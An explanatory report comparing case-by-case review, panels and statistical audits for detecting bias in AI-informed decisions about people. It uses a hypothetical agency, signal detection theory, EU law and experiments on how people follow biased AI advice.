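# Checking AI-informed decisions for bias: single reviewers, panels and statistical audits

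## Three ways to check decisions made with AI

Public agencies, employers, banks and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to help them make decisions about people. A system may score an applicant, rank candidates or recommend a yes or a no, and a person often makes the final decision. These systems can treat one group of people worse than another, for instance because they learned from unfair past decisions or because their data describe some groups badly. Organisations look for this bias in three main ways: one person reviews each case, several people judge the same case, or an analyst compares outcomes across many cases.

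A hypothetical agency makes the three methods easier to compare. It decides 10,000 applications a year, 8,000 from people in group A and 2,000 from people in group B. An AI system reads each file and recommends approval or refusal, and an official then decides. Without bias, the agency would approve 60% of each group, which is 4,800 people in group A and 1,200 in group B. It actually approves 60% of group A but only 54% of group B, or 1,080 people, so it wrongly refuses 120 people in group B. The example starts with no other mistakes, so all the approvals and the other 4,000 refusals (3,200 in group A and 800 in group B) are correct.

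### Who sees what, and when

In **case-by-case review**, one person looks at one AI-informed decision at a time and accepts or changes it, normally before the applicant hears the outcome. A decision that departs from the AI's recommendation is called an override. The reviewer has the whole file, including details the system could not use. They do not see the other 9,999 applications, though they may remember some. With systems that only advise, the reviewer is typically the system's ordinary user, as the research programme AlgoSoc points out, so the same person uses the advice and checks it. That person may also have many other duties. AlgoSoc cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who counted eight roles that organisations give to a human in this position, only one of which includes correcting error and bias.

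In **panel review**, two or more people read the same case file and judge it separately or together. Their judgements are then combined by a rule, such as a majority vote, an average score or a requirement that everyone agree. Whoever designs the panel decides whether its members also see the AI's recommendation or each other's opinions. Like a single reviewer, a panel can change only the decision in front of it, either before it takes effect or on appeal.

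An **aggregate audit** is a statistical comparison of outcomes or errors between groups across many decisions. The analyst works from a table that lists the applicant's group, the AI's recommendation and the result for each decision, and may never open a case file. The analyst can see from the table that group B fares worse, but cannot tell which 120 of the group's 920 refusals were wrong. The findings can lead the agency to change the process (the model, its cut-off score or the instructions to staff) or reopen old cases. An audit can only happen once there are enough decisions to compare, and by then the 120 people wrongly refused have already received their refusal letters.

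According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), real-time oversight can be the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output does harm. But that person must first notice that something is wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things an overseer needs: the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job. The agency's case reviewer has power over each decision but knows little about the pattern across cases, while the analyst who knows the pattern cannot, alone, help anyone affected by it.

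### Four things that go by the name of bias

People say "bias" when they mean any of four things, and the three designs are good at finding different ones.

The simplest problem is a wrong decision in a single case. For example, a qualified applicant might be refused because a clerk mistyped their income. The applicant has a legitimate complaint whatever group they belong to, but one such error is not evidence of bias.

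Noise is unwanted scatter between judgements of the same or similar cases, with no consistent direction. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates such scatter with a 20-gram mass weighed repeatedly on a balance. The readings spread around 20 grams, typically missing by about 0.2 grams. If the balance read 19 grams on average, it would also have a bias. If tired officials at the agency wrongly refused 100 people in group A and wrongly approved another 100 in the same group, they would make 200 mistakes, but the approval rate would stay at 60%.

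A disparity is a measured difference between groups in outcomes or errors. The agency's disparity is six percentage points, or an impact ratio (group B's approval rate divided by group A's) of 0.90. Bias can produce a disparity, but so can other things, such as a real difference in the share of each group that meets the criteria.

From here on, **bias** means a systematic tilt in decisions for or against a group, caused by group membership itself or by something that stands in for it, such as a postcode or an accent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked hiring example of bias through a stand-in. Applicants record video answers to interview questions, one module transcribes the speech, and another scores the transcript for suitability from 0 to 100%. Poor audio makes the transcription less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not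 English. This can lower their scores even if the system has no information about where they come from.

In the invented agency, the whole disparity is bias because, by assumption, both groups would have had 60% approval rates without it. A real agency would have the 54% and 60% rates in its records, but not the rates an unbiased process would have produced. Much of the difficulty of auditing comes from not knowing those rates.

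### Detecting faults as a signal detection problem

Reviewers who check decisions may be unable to tell a faulty decision from a sound one, or they may tell them apart well enough but still let most of the faulty ones through because they are reluctant to object. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two failures. Stafford recounts in *good bias* that the theory came out of wartime studies of radar operators, who had to decide from a flickering screen whether an aircraft was there.

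The agency's reviewer is trying to detect faulty refusals. Overturning a faulty refusal is a hit, and letting it stand is a miss. Overturning a sound refusal is a false alarm, and letting it stand is a correct rejection. The theory assumes that each file gives the reviewer some evidence, weak or strong, that the refusal is faulty. The evidence is stronger on average for faulty refusals, but some sound refusals look suspicious and some faulty ones look fine. The reviewer sets a threshold for the evidence, called the criterion, and overturns every refusal above it.

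Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is how far the criterion lies from the midpoint between them. Both follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The value of c is negative for a reviewer who readily calls things faulty and positive for one who is reluctant to. Response bias here means this readiness or reluctance, not prejudice, though a reviewer who requires stronger evidence to help group B than to help group A would also be biased in the ordinary sense.

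Wixted gives an example of two people taking a memory test, who must say which of 50 faces they have seen before. One gets 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones right. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but wrongly says yes to half the new ones, and so scores only 74% overall. Their memories are equally good, since both have a d′ of 2.0, and their scores differ only because the second person says yes more readily.

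The table assumes that the agency's reviewers also have a d′ of 2.0, which may be too high, and that they check all 4,120 refusals. It uses hit and false-alarm rates rounded to whole percentages, and adds a reviewer as reluctant as Wixted's second person is eager.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty refusals overturned (of 120) | Sound refusals overturned (of 4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
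| Eager (c = −1) | 98% | 50% | 118 | 2,000 |
| Neutral (c = 0) | 84% | 16% | 101 | 640 |
| Reluctant (c = +1) | 50% | 2% | 60 | 80 |

In the neutral reviewer's row, the gap in approval rates shrinks from six points to about one if the false alarms fall evenly on sound refusals in both groups. But wrong decisions rise from 120 to 659, and nearly all of them are wrongful approvals. An audit that measured only approval rates would show an improvement.

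Where should the criterion be, then? The answer depends on how rare faults are and what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a paper about testing how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the standard formula (2026):

$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{sound})}{\Pr(\text{faulty})} \times \frac{\text{value of a correct rejection} + \text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{value of a hit} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

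The reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a faulty decision as from a sound one. At the agency, sound refusals outnumber faulty ones by 33 to 1. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, β* is about 33, and a reviewer with a d′ of 2.0 does best by overturning roughly 27 of the 120 faulty refusals, along with 12 sound ones. If a wrongful refusal matters ten times as much as a wrongful approval, the same reviewer should overturn about 79 faulty refusals and 218 sound ones. A low override rate may therefore be a sensible response to rare faults and weak evidence rather than a sign of lazy reviewers.

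In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied this theory to AI oversight because, they argue, oversight reduces risk only if people reliably detect errors. They count unfair outputs as errors, as well as inaccurate ones. The theory helps an agency choose a remedy. If reviewers lack sensitivity, the agency has to give them better information or training. If reviewers have sensitivity but still don't report errors, the agency should examine their incentives, instructions and time pressure, all of which Wixted lists as influences on the criterion. Langer and colleagues group the influences on sensitivity and the criterion by whether they come from the task, the system or the person.

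Before anyone can count how often reviewers catch or miss unfair decisions, they have to choose a standard of fairness, a difficulty that mostly doesn't arise with plain inaccuracy. One standard might require that equally qualified people get the same answer, while another might require that both groups have the same approval rate. A refusal can be sound under one standard and faulty under the other, so a reviewer who flags it may score a hit or a false alarm depending on the standard chosen. The example of the invented agency avoids this problem by fixing the right answer in advance.

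A test of a real reviewer must include sound decisions as well as faulty ones, since a reviewer who flags every planted fault may simply be flagging everything. Wixted calls leaving out one of the two kinds a surprisingly common mistake. Overall accuracy can also hide a change in the reviewer's criterion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this point by comparing AI systems that recommend an answer with "hypothesis-driven" ones, which help people weigh the evidence for an answer themselves. People using the hypothesis-driven kind kept thresholds similar to those they had without AI.

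### Oversight in layers

Signal detection theory describes a person looking for faults but doesn't specify where in the organisation that person should work. Gaube and colleagues propose at least three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight monitors single outputs and can halt, change or override them before they do harm. Systemic oversight monitors the system across many cases and can retrain or redesign it, or change the work around it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

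In their hiring example, a hiring manager works in the real-time layer and sees one applicant's video, with a tool that warns of bad audio and transcription errors. The manager can ignore the AI's score and judge the applicant independently. A technician in the systemic layer watches a dashboard of fairness measures, including shifts in suitability ratings between subgroups, and can stop the scoring module. Compliance officers judge whether the problems others report are fairness problems, suggest remedies, and can also stop the module.

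Case-by-case review belongs to the real-time layer, and the aggregate audit belongs mainly to the systemic one, where Gaube and colleagues place the monitoring of group fairness. A panel has no layer of its own and is usually real-time oversight by more people. Adding people can blur responsibility, a risk the team noticed with two designated overseers when it filled in its template for the hiring case. The framework is useful because people at each layer report to those at the others. A hiring manager who keeps seeing garbled transcripts from speakers with the same accent has no statistics on the problem, but reporting it may help a technician explain a drifting metric.

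### What European law requires

European Union law favours the real-time layer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face decisions based solely on automated processing when those decisions significantly affect them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* gives access to jobs and healthcare as examples, and criticises current legislation for not specifying what counts as adequate human supervision. An organisation can respond to Article 22 by adding a reviewer, but that reviewer may add very little. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if operators accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. Its example is a risk-scoring tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation,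 but in practice they frequently followed the score.

The EU's AI Act addresses this weakness more directly for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, which the European Commission's online text of *Article 14* describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Article 14(5) adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

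In a talk summarised by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg noted that people can check every output or only samples, while a system runs or after someone complains. The AI Act's human oversight duty covers only part of this range, because oversight has to take place during use and the overseer must be able to intervene. On that reading, an aggregate audit of last year's decisions would not satisfy Article 14 by itself, however much bias it found.

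None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

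The same regulation makes aggregate audits easier. To compare groups, an analyst must know who belongs to each, but data protection law restricts the use of sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity. Before this regulation amended it, the AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems process such data to find and correct bias. The amendment extends that permission to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. It cites biased tools for scoring applications for public permits and licences as one of the reasons for the change.

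## Why a single case rarely shows bias

A case reviewer at the agency has one file to work with at a time, and any sign of bias has to come from that file. A short argument suggests that they will rarely find one:

- Bias is a difference in how the agency treats similar people from different groups.
- One file records how the agency treated one person.
- The file leaves out the comparison, which is how the agency would have treated a similar person from the other group.
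- One file is therefore weak evidence of bias.

Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, illustrate the missing comparison with someone who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant but doesn't know how that civil servant treats everyone else. Goldin and Rouse (2000), who studied whether blind auditions helped women get into symphony orchestras, likewise wrote that people allege sex bias in hiring in many occupations, but that it is "extremely difficult to prove". The argument that a single case rarely shows bias is mostly right, but its premises have exceptions that matter to an agency that relies on case review.

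### What one refusal is worth as evidence

Bias caused 120 of the invented agency's 920 refusals in group B (13%), and nothing in a file marks which ones. Suppose a reviewer has no idea whether the agency is biased and gives each possibility a 50% chance. They open one group B file and find a refusal. The biased process refuses 46% of group B and a fair one would refuse 40%, so the refusal changes the odds only slightly:

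$$\text{odds of bias} = \frac{0.50}{0.50} \times \frac{0.46}{0.40} = 1.15, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{1.15}{2.15} \approx 53\%$$

An approval would have lowered the probability to 47%. The 53% is only the chance that the agency is biased at all. The chance that bias caused this particular refusal is 13% of that, or about 7%.

Even a much larger bias would give someone reviewing a single case only limited evidence. *Gender and Racial Unconscious Bias in Hiring* (2022) describes an experiment in which evaluators rated the same academic CV under a man's or a woman's name. They judged the man worth hiring about 73% of the time and the woman about 45%. A single rejection of the woman is therefore only about twice as likely from these evaluators as from evaluators who treated her like the man (55% against 27%). A reviewer who initially thought bias was 50% likely would raise that estimate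 to about 67% after seeing the rejection. The researchers could detect the bias because they compared ratings of CVs that differed only in the name. Organisations can do the same with matched test files.

Evidence does build up over many cases, but a reviewer who tallied enough of them to detect bias would be doing an audit. At the agency, they would need roughly 400 group B decisions before the evidence typically favoured bias by 20 to 1. They would also need to know that a fair process approves 60%, which no real reviewer knows.

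### Finding a fault and finding its cause

So far the reviewer has used only the fact of the refusal. If they also read the file, they may find that the applicant met every requirement. That is much stronger evidence that something went wrong, but not necessarily evidence of bias. Jakob and colleagues, building on an older definition from social psychology, describe judging discrimination as a two-step process. Observers first work out what a just decision would have been and compare it with the actual one. If the two differ, they then decide whether the person's group or something else caused the difference.

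A reviewer can often find a fault in a decision without knowing how the agency treats anyone else. If the rule is to approve every applicant below a fixed income, the reviewer can compare the file with the rule. When the criteria are vaguer, such as "potential" or "good character", the reviewer has little to judge the decision against except how the agency has applied those criteria to other people.

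Even when a refusal is clearly wrong, its cause is harder to find, because the file looks the same whether bias or an ordinary slip caused it. Suppose that slips also made the agency refuse 5% of the qualified applicants in each group, adding 60 wrongful refusals in group B to the 120 caused by bias. A reviewer who had proved that one group B refusal was wrong could then put the chance that bias caused it at two in three, but only if they knew that the agency wrongly refuses 15% of qualified people in group B and 5% in group A.

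Group membership also tends to coincide with other factors that could explain a decision. Jakob and colleagues mention a Muslim applicant who fails to get a flat. The landlord may have objected to the applicant's religion, or the successful candidate may have documented better finances.

Bias may also be most common in ambiguous files, where a reviewer can defend either decision and a fault is hardest to prove. In the CV experiment, evaluators' ratings of a second CV, from a candidate for tenure, did not differ significantly between the man's and the woman's name. *Gender and Racial Unconscious Bias in Hiring* interprets this as a sign that women face more risk of discrimination when information about their qualifications is ambiguous.

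### The same figures in a table and in pieces

Reviewers see many files over a year, but they may miss a pattern they have to piece together from memory. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1980s, and Faye Crosby and colleagues published an early experiment in 1986. Gilbert's *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them* describes the design of several such studies. Students read about an imaginary company that discriminated by sex in all ten of its departments. Half of them saw the data on sex, performance and salary in one large table, and the other half saw it one department at a time. Both groups had the same figures, but the students with the table were much more likely to spot the discrimination.

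Cordova (1992), in *Cognitive limitations and affirmative action*, looked at whether people notice a pay gap between men and women and whether they attribute it to discrimination. According to the summary in Opotow (1992), *Affirmative Action and Social Justice*, people could recognise the gap whether they saw aggregate data or one case after another, but only those who saw aggregate data attributed it to sex discrimination.

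Rutte and colleagues found an exception in 1994. In *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, they again gave people the qualifications and salaries of women and men in ten departments, and they underpaid one sex relative to its qualifications. People easily detected the unfairness when the better-qualified sex earned less within the same department, but they found other discrimination harder to detect. Suppose the women in a department average 12 years' experience and earn £38,000, while the men average 10 years and earn £40,000. The unfairness is easy to see because the women have more experience but earn less. If the women instead average 8 years and earn £30,000, a reader has to know what a year of experience is worth elsewhere in the company to judge whether the £10,000 gap is too big.

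In two further experiments with ten departments, reported in *Detecting Salary Discrimination Against Male and Female Managers*, Rutte and Messick (1996) found that judgements of fairness depend on the amount of information as well as its format. They suggested that people may make mistakes both in taking in the figures and in explaining them. Layout can also affect which moral considerations influence people's judgements. *Beyond the incident* (2024) reports experiments in which people perceived more discrimination when the victims had little control, but the effect was significant only when they saw the cases in a table. Tables have faults too. In *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, Hsee and Li (2022) showed that people judging discrimination overlook what they could infer but can't see.

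A case reviewer has less information than the students who saw one department at a time, because each department's figures included both women and men, while an application file describes one person. The format experiments therefore probably understate how hard it is to detect bias from a single case. However, the company that Gilbert describes discriminated in every department, so the table may only have made people more ready to suspect discrimination, rather than better at recognising it.

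### Screening 256 pay decisions

Jakob and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing faulty decisions with sound ones. They knew of no earlier study that had separated sensitivity from response bias in judgements of discrimination.

The participants, recruited online, first learned a company's rule for pay rises from examples. In each example, they saw an anonymous employee's scores on three criteria, predicted whether a panel of supervisors had granted a rise, and then saw the panel's decision. At this stage the panel always followed the rule, which was to grant a rise if the three scores averaged more than 3.5. Participants moved on once they had correctly predicted 18 out of 20 consecutive decisions. They then learned that there had been complaints about biased decisions, and were asked to flag suspicious ones for closer scrutiny. Each participant screened 256 decisions, seeing a portrait,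 a name, the three scores and the outcome for each. All were close calls, with average scores near 3.5.

Study 1 had 247 participants. The panel broke the rule in 64 of the 256 decisions, by denying rises to 32 women who deserved them and granting rises to 32 men who didn't. Equal numbers of women and men deserved a rise, but the panel gave one to 25% of the women and 75% of the men. Participants' average sensitivity (d′) was 1.66 and their average response bias (c) was 0.15, a slight lean towards leaving decisions alone. These averages were 1.78 and 0.14 in Study 2, and 1.74 and 0.17 in Study 3.

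These respectable scores measure skill at applying a rule more than skill at detecting bias. In Study 3, the panel broke the rule 96 times, equally often for women and men, and gave pay rises to half of the women and half of the men. The faults were unrelated to gender, and participants detected them about as well as in Study 1. In Study 5, another 243 people made the pay decisions themselves, with no mention of bias, and had a sensitivity of 1.89.

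Participants suspected bias more readily when the panel had denied a woman a rise or granted one to a man, whether or not the decision was faulty. This effect of stereotypes was small (about 0.10 on the scale of d′ and c in Study 1, and 0.04 in Study 3), and there was no sign in Study 3 that stereotypes changed sensitivity. The outcome had a larger effect. Participants needed less evidence to flag a denied rise than a granted one, by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 on the same scale. Participants in Study 5 also leaned towards granting rises, so this may reflect generosity rather than a special suspicion of harmful decisions. In either case, reviewers like these would be more likely to miss undeserved approvals in group A than undeserved refusals in group B.

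After the 256 decisions, participants rated the panel's gender bias on a scale from 0 to 4. A rating of 2 meant no bias. Higher ratings meant bias against women, the stereotypical direction, and lower ratings meant bias against men.

| What the panel did | Rises granted to women | Rises granted to men | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured men | 25% | 75% | 3.01 |
| Favoured neither | 50% | 50% | 2.24 |
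| Favoured women | 75% | 25% | 1.62 |

Participants who screened one case at a time did pick up the direction of the bias. But they perceived a slight bias against women when there was none, and when the panel favoured women as strongly as it had favoured men, their average rating moved less than half as far from the midpoint. Counting the decisions would have shown that the two biases were the same size. The agency's gap is six percentage points, compared with fifty in the study, so its reviewers seem unlikely to notice it at all.

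Study 4 is more worrying for case review. Its 240 participants checked decisions that placed trainees in one of two equally respected departments. The panel's mistakes depended on gender in the same way as in Study 1, but no familiar stereotype linked either department to men or women. Participants hardly noticed the pattern, rating all four kinds of mistake as about equally common (between 2.8 and 3.0 on a scale from 0, never, to 6, always), although two of the four never happened. This may be partly because the instructions asked them to look for errors and did not mention bias. Still, the result suggests that reviewers would struggle to notice a bias that works through a postcode, because no stereotype would prompt them to look for it.

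The participants were not trained reviewers. All were White, aged 18 to 49, and lived in one of five English-speaking countries, and they judged only gender bias. Men were slightly more sensitive than women in every study. Jakob and colleagues suspect this is due more to who signs up for online experiments than to a real difference between the sexes.

### How many flags would be correct

To see what this performance would mean at the agency, it helps to turn d′ and c back into hit and false-alarm rates:

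$$H = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad F = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

Here Φ, the inverse of z, converts a number of standard deviations into a proportion. The formulas hold only if c is the distance from the midpoint between the two averages, as defined earlier. Jakob and colleagues must be using that midpoint, because they read 0.15 as a lean towards "unbiased". If they had measured c from the average for sound decisions, 0.15 would mean that participants flagged 44% of the sound decisions, a strong lean towards "biased".

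For Study 1, the hit rate is Φ(0.68), or 75%, and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−0.98), or 16%. The other two studies give nearly the same rates. The table applies the Study 1 rates to sets of decisions with different proportions of faults.

| Decisions checked | Faulty | Faulty ones flagged | Sound ones flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 pay decisions in Study 1 | 64 | 48 | 31 | 61% |
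| 920 refusals in group B | 120 | 90 | 128 | 41% |
| 4,120 refusals in both groups | 120 | 90 | 640 | 12% |
| All 10,000 decisions | 120 | 90 | 1,581 | 5% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row, so their flags become less reliable only because faults become rarer. A manager who found that seven out of eight flagged refusals were sound might call the reviewers careless, even though they did as well as the participants in Study 1.

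The flags are more useful when someone counts them by group. These reviewers would flag 24% of the refusals in group B and 16% of those in group A, because group B's refusals include the faulty ones. But reviewers who were more inclined to suspect refusals in group B would produce a similar gap even if the agency had treated everyone fairly.

### When one file is enough

Sometimes the file itself contains the comparison. If the score sheet includes the line "group B: minus 5 points", the reviewer can add the five points back and see what an identical applicant from group A would have scored. If software calculated the score, this one file is also evidence about every other applicant in group B, because the software applies the same rule to all of them. A careful reviewer can then find in a minute what an audit might take months to find. Such files are probably rare. As Jakob and colleagues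 point out, many societies strongly disapprove of prejudice, so people who discriminate often disguise it. For example, a reviewer who didn't know who lived in a particular area would see nothing wrong with the line "postcode: minus 5 points".

A remark can also reveal bias in a single decision. If an official writes that the agency has already approved enough people from group B, the reviewer has strong evidence about that official, though much less about their colleagues. Most remarks are harder to interpret. In the CV experiment, one evaluator wrote "We would have to see her job talk" in the margin of the tenure candidate's rating sheet. A careful evaluator could write that about anyone, so it became suspicious only when the researchers compared the sheets and found four times as many doubtful comments when the CV had a woman's name.

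An organisation can also supply the comparison by having people judge candidates side by side. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (2016), Iris Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Max Bazerman found that evaluators relied more on individual performance when they judged candidates together, and more on gender stereotypes when they judged them separately. This fits the exception that Rutte and colleagues found, in which people readily notice when the better-qualified of two groups in front of them gets less.

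The agency could try something similar by giving a reviewer a refused file from group B together with an approved file from group A. If the refused applicant was clearly better qualified, the reviewer would see that the agency had treated the two unequally. They still couldn't tell whether the cause was bias or a slip, because either can produce the same pair. Bohnet and colleagues, however, studied people making decisions rather than checking them. Officials who compare applicants before deciding may treat them more fairly, without anyone having to detect bias afterwards.

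## What single reviewers do with biased AI advice

The people who screened pay decisions for Jakob and colleagues had no AI advice, whereas the agency's officials see an AI recommendation on every file. Officials may over-rely on it, which is the automation bias that the AI Act warns about, or discount it even when it is good, which researchers call algorithm aversion. If the AI is biased, officials who over-rely on it will pass the bias on. Algorithm aversion protects applicants only if the officials' own judgement is fairer than the AI's.

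### 1,411 professionals and two AI systems

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on how single reviewers use biased AI advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes it. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. They also played a game in which they borrowed 100 units, saw the loan grow to 300 and decided how much to pay back.

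The researchers then trained AI systems to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used applicants' gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality. The generic AI gave men much better grades than women, and Germans slightly better grades than Italians.

Finally, 1,411 professionals in the two countries each made 12 choices between two applicants. Human resources professionals picked someone to do the sums, and banking professionals picked someone to lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. 460 of them had no AI, 474 had the fair one and 477 had the generic one. People with an AI saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. They also knew which kind they had, because the researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

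The professionals took little notice of either system. Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. According to the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), bankers with the generic AI got back 110 units per loan on average and would have got 120 by always following it. The second figure is probably too high, because the researchers trained the AI on these same applicants and kept no separate test set. Professionals without an AI did no better than chance. Because the professionals made so little use of the AI, the researchers speak of algorithm aversion more than automation bias.

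Aversion did not stop the AI's bias from affecting decisions, however. Without an AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. The regression in the full report implies that a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical man. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared. The conference paper reports that with the generic AI, the professionals favoured men instead. The full report finds that reversal only among male professionals, and finds that across the whole sample the generic AI only reduced men's disadvantage.

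The results for nationality are less favourable to the fair AI, which left German professionals' existing bias against Italians unchanged. The generic AI made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the change was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias when they decided alone. So advice that people mostly ignored still shifted their decisions. A small shift matters little in one decision, but this one was always in the same direction, so it can add up over many.

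Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people overrode the fair AI to favour the applicants they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when it matched their preferences. Other researchers have called this pattern selective adherence. Their evidence for it is weaker than it sounds, because someone who ignored the AI completely would also agree with it more often when it matched their preferences. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. They clearly brought their own biases to the task, but the AI doesn't seem to have made those biases more influential.

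The professionals also had little insight into what they were doing. Those who used the generic AI rated it as fair as others rated the fair one, even though the researchers had told them how it worked. How much they said they relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it, so an agency would learn very little by asking its officials whether they check the AI's advice. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

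Low reliance can even make a biased process look fair. Suppose the AI at the invented agency recommends exactly the decisions described earlier, including the 120 wrongful refusals in group B. If officials followed it 55% of the time and did the opposite the rest of the time, in both cases regardless of the merits, they would approve 51.0% of group A and 50.4% of group B. The gap would shrink from six points to less than one, but wrong decisions would rise from 120 to about 4,500. The agency needs officials who override the AI more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

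### Copying a biased AI

In an American experiment, people were much more willing to follow biased AI advice. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 528 people online to screen CVs for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, participants saw five candidates. Two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and earlier raters had judged these four work histories to be about equally good. The fifth was unqualified, which helped disguise the study's purpose and catch participants who weren't paying attention.

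Participants had four minutes to pick three candidates for interview. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other, so the researchers could measure how often most of those chosen were white. Each participant did the task first without AI and then, in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI. For moderate bias, they used the rates at which three real language models had favoured white candidates in a screening test, or reversed those rates. For severe bias, the AI recommended candidates from only one group.

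| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people did, high-status jobs | How often people did, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74–77% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards the others | 24–26% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
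| Severe bias towards the others | 0% | 9% | 14% |

With moderate bias, people's choices did not differ significantly from the AI's rates. With severe bias, they followed the AI slightly less, but still mostly agreed with it. Even people who called the recommendations poor shifted towards the candidates the AI recommended. The evidence is strongest for severe bias, as some of the comparisons between moderately biased advice and neutral or no advice were not statistically significant. The researchers also had to drop about a third of the 2,300 screening tasks, partly because of an error in the recommendations that some participants saw.

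Some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious associations, before they screened the CVs. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that this reduced bias by 13%, and suggests that companies could include such tests in their hiring training. This is more confident than the evidence supports, because in the paper itself the 13% is a trend, and none of the pairwise comparisons behind it was significant.

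### Why one group ignored the AI and the other copied it

Biased advice shifted decisions towards the bias in both experiments, weakly in the European one and very strongly in the American one. The most likely reason for the difference is how much other information people had. In the American experiment, Wilson and colleagues made the four main candidates equally good, so the AI's advice worked as a tie-breaker and following it didn't mean choosing a weaker candidate. The European professionals compared applicants who differed in income, education and interview score. They had also listed their own preferences shortly beforehand, and their pay depended on the result.

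They also knew whether their AI took account of gender and nationality, while the American participants did not know that the study was about bias. The Americans worked under a time limit, and most had little hiring experience. Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much each mattered. If the tie-breaker explanation is right, officials at the agency will rely on the AI most in borderline files, where it is also hardest for a reviewer to prove a decision wrong.

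In the American experiment, the researchers left out of their analysis the 15% of tasks in which someone picked the unqualified candidate, a mistake that a reviewer could have caught. In the remaining tasks, any three of the four qualified candidates were a reasonable choice, so a supervisor who reread one of these shortlists would have had no grounds to object to it. The bias appeared only when the researchers counted choices across hundreds of tasks.

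### Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

The best evidence for case review comes from a setting where the AI made mistakes that a person could see. Starting in 2016, workers who answered calls about possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gave each report a risk score. The workers then decided whether the county should investigate.

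In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied workers' decisions during a technical fault that caused the tool to display some wrong scores. They found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In signal detection terms, the workers had some sensitivity to the tool's errors and had not simply become more willing to object to every recommendation.

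The workers could do this because they knew things the score left out, such as what the caller said had happened to the child. The tool calculated the score from administrative records, such as a family's earlier contact with public services. A long record might produce a high score for a trivial complaint, and a family with hardly any record might be the subject of a very serious one.

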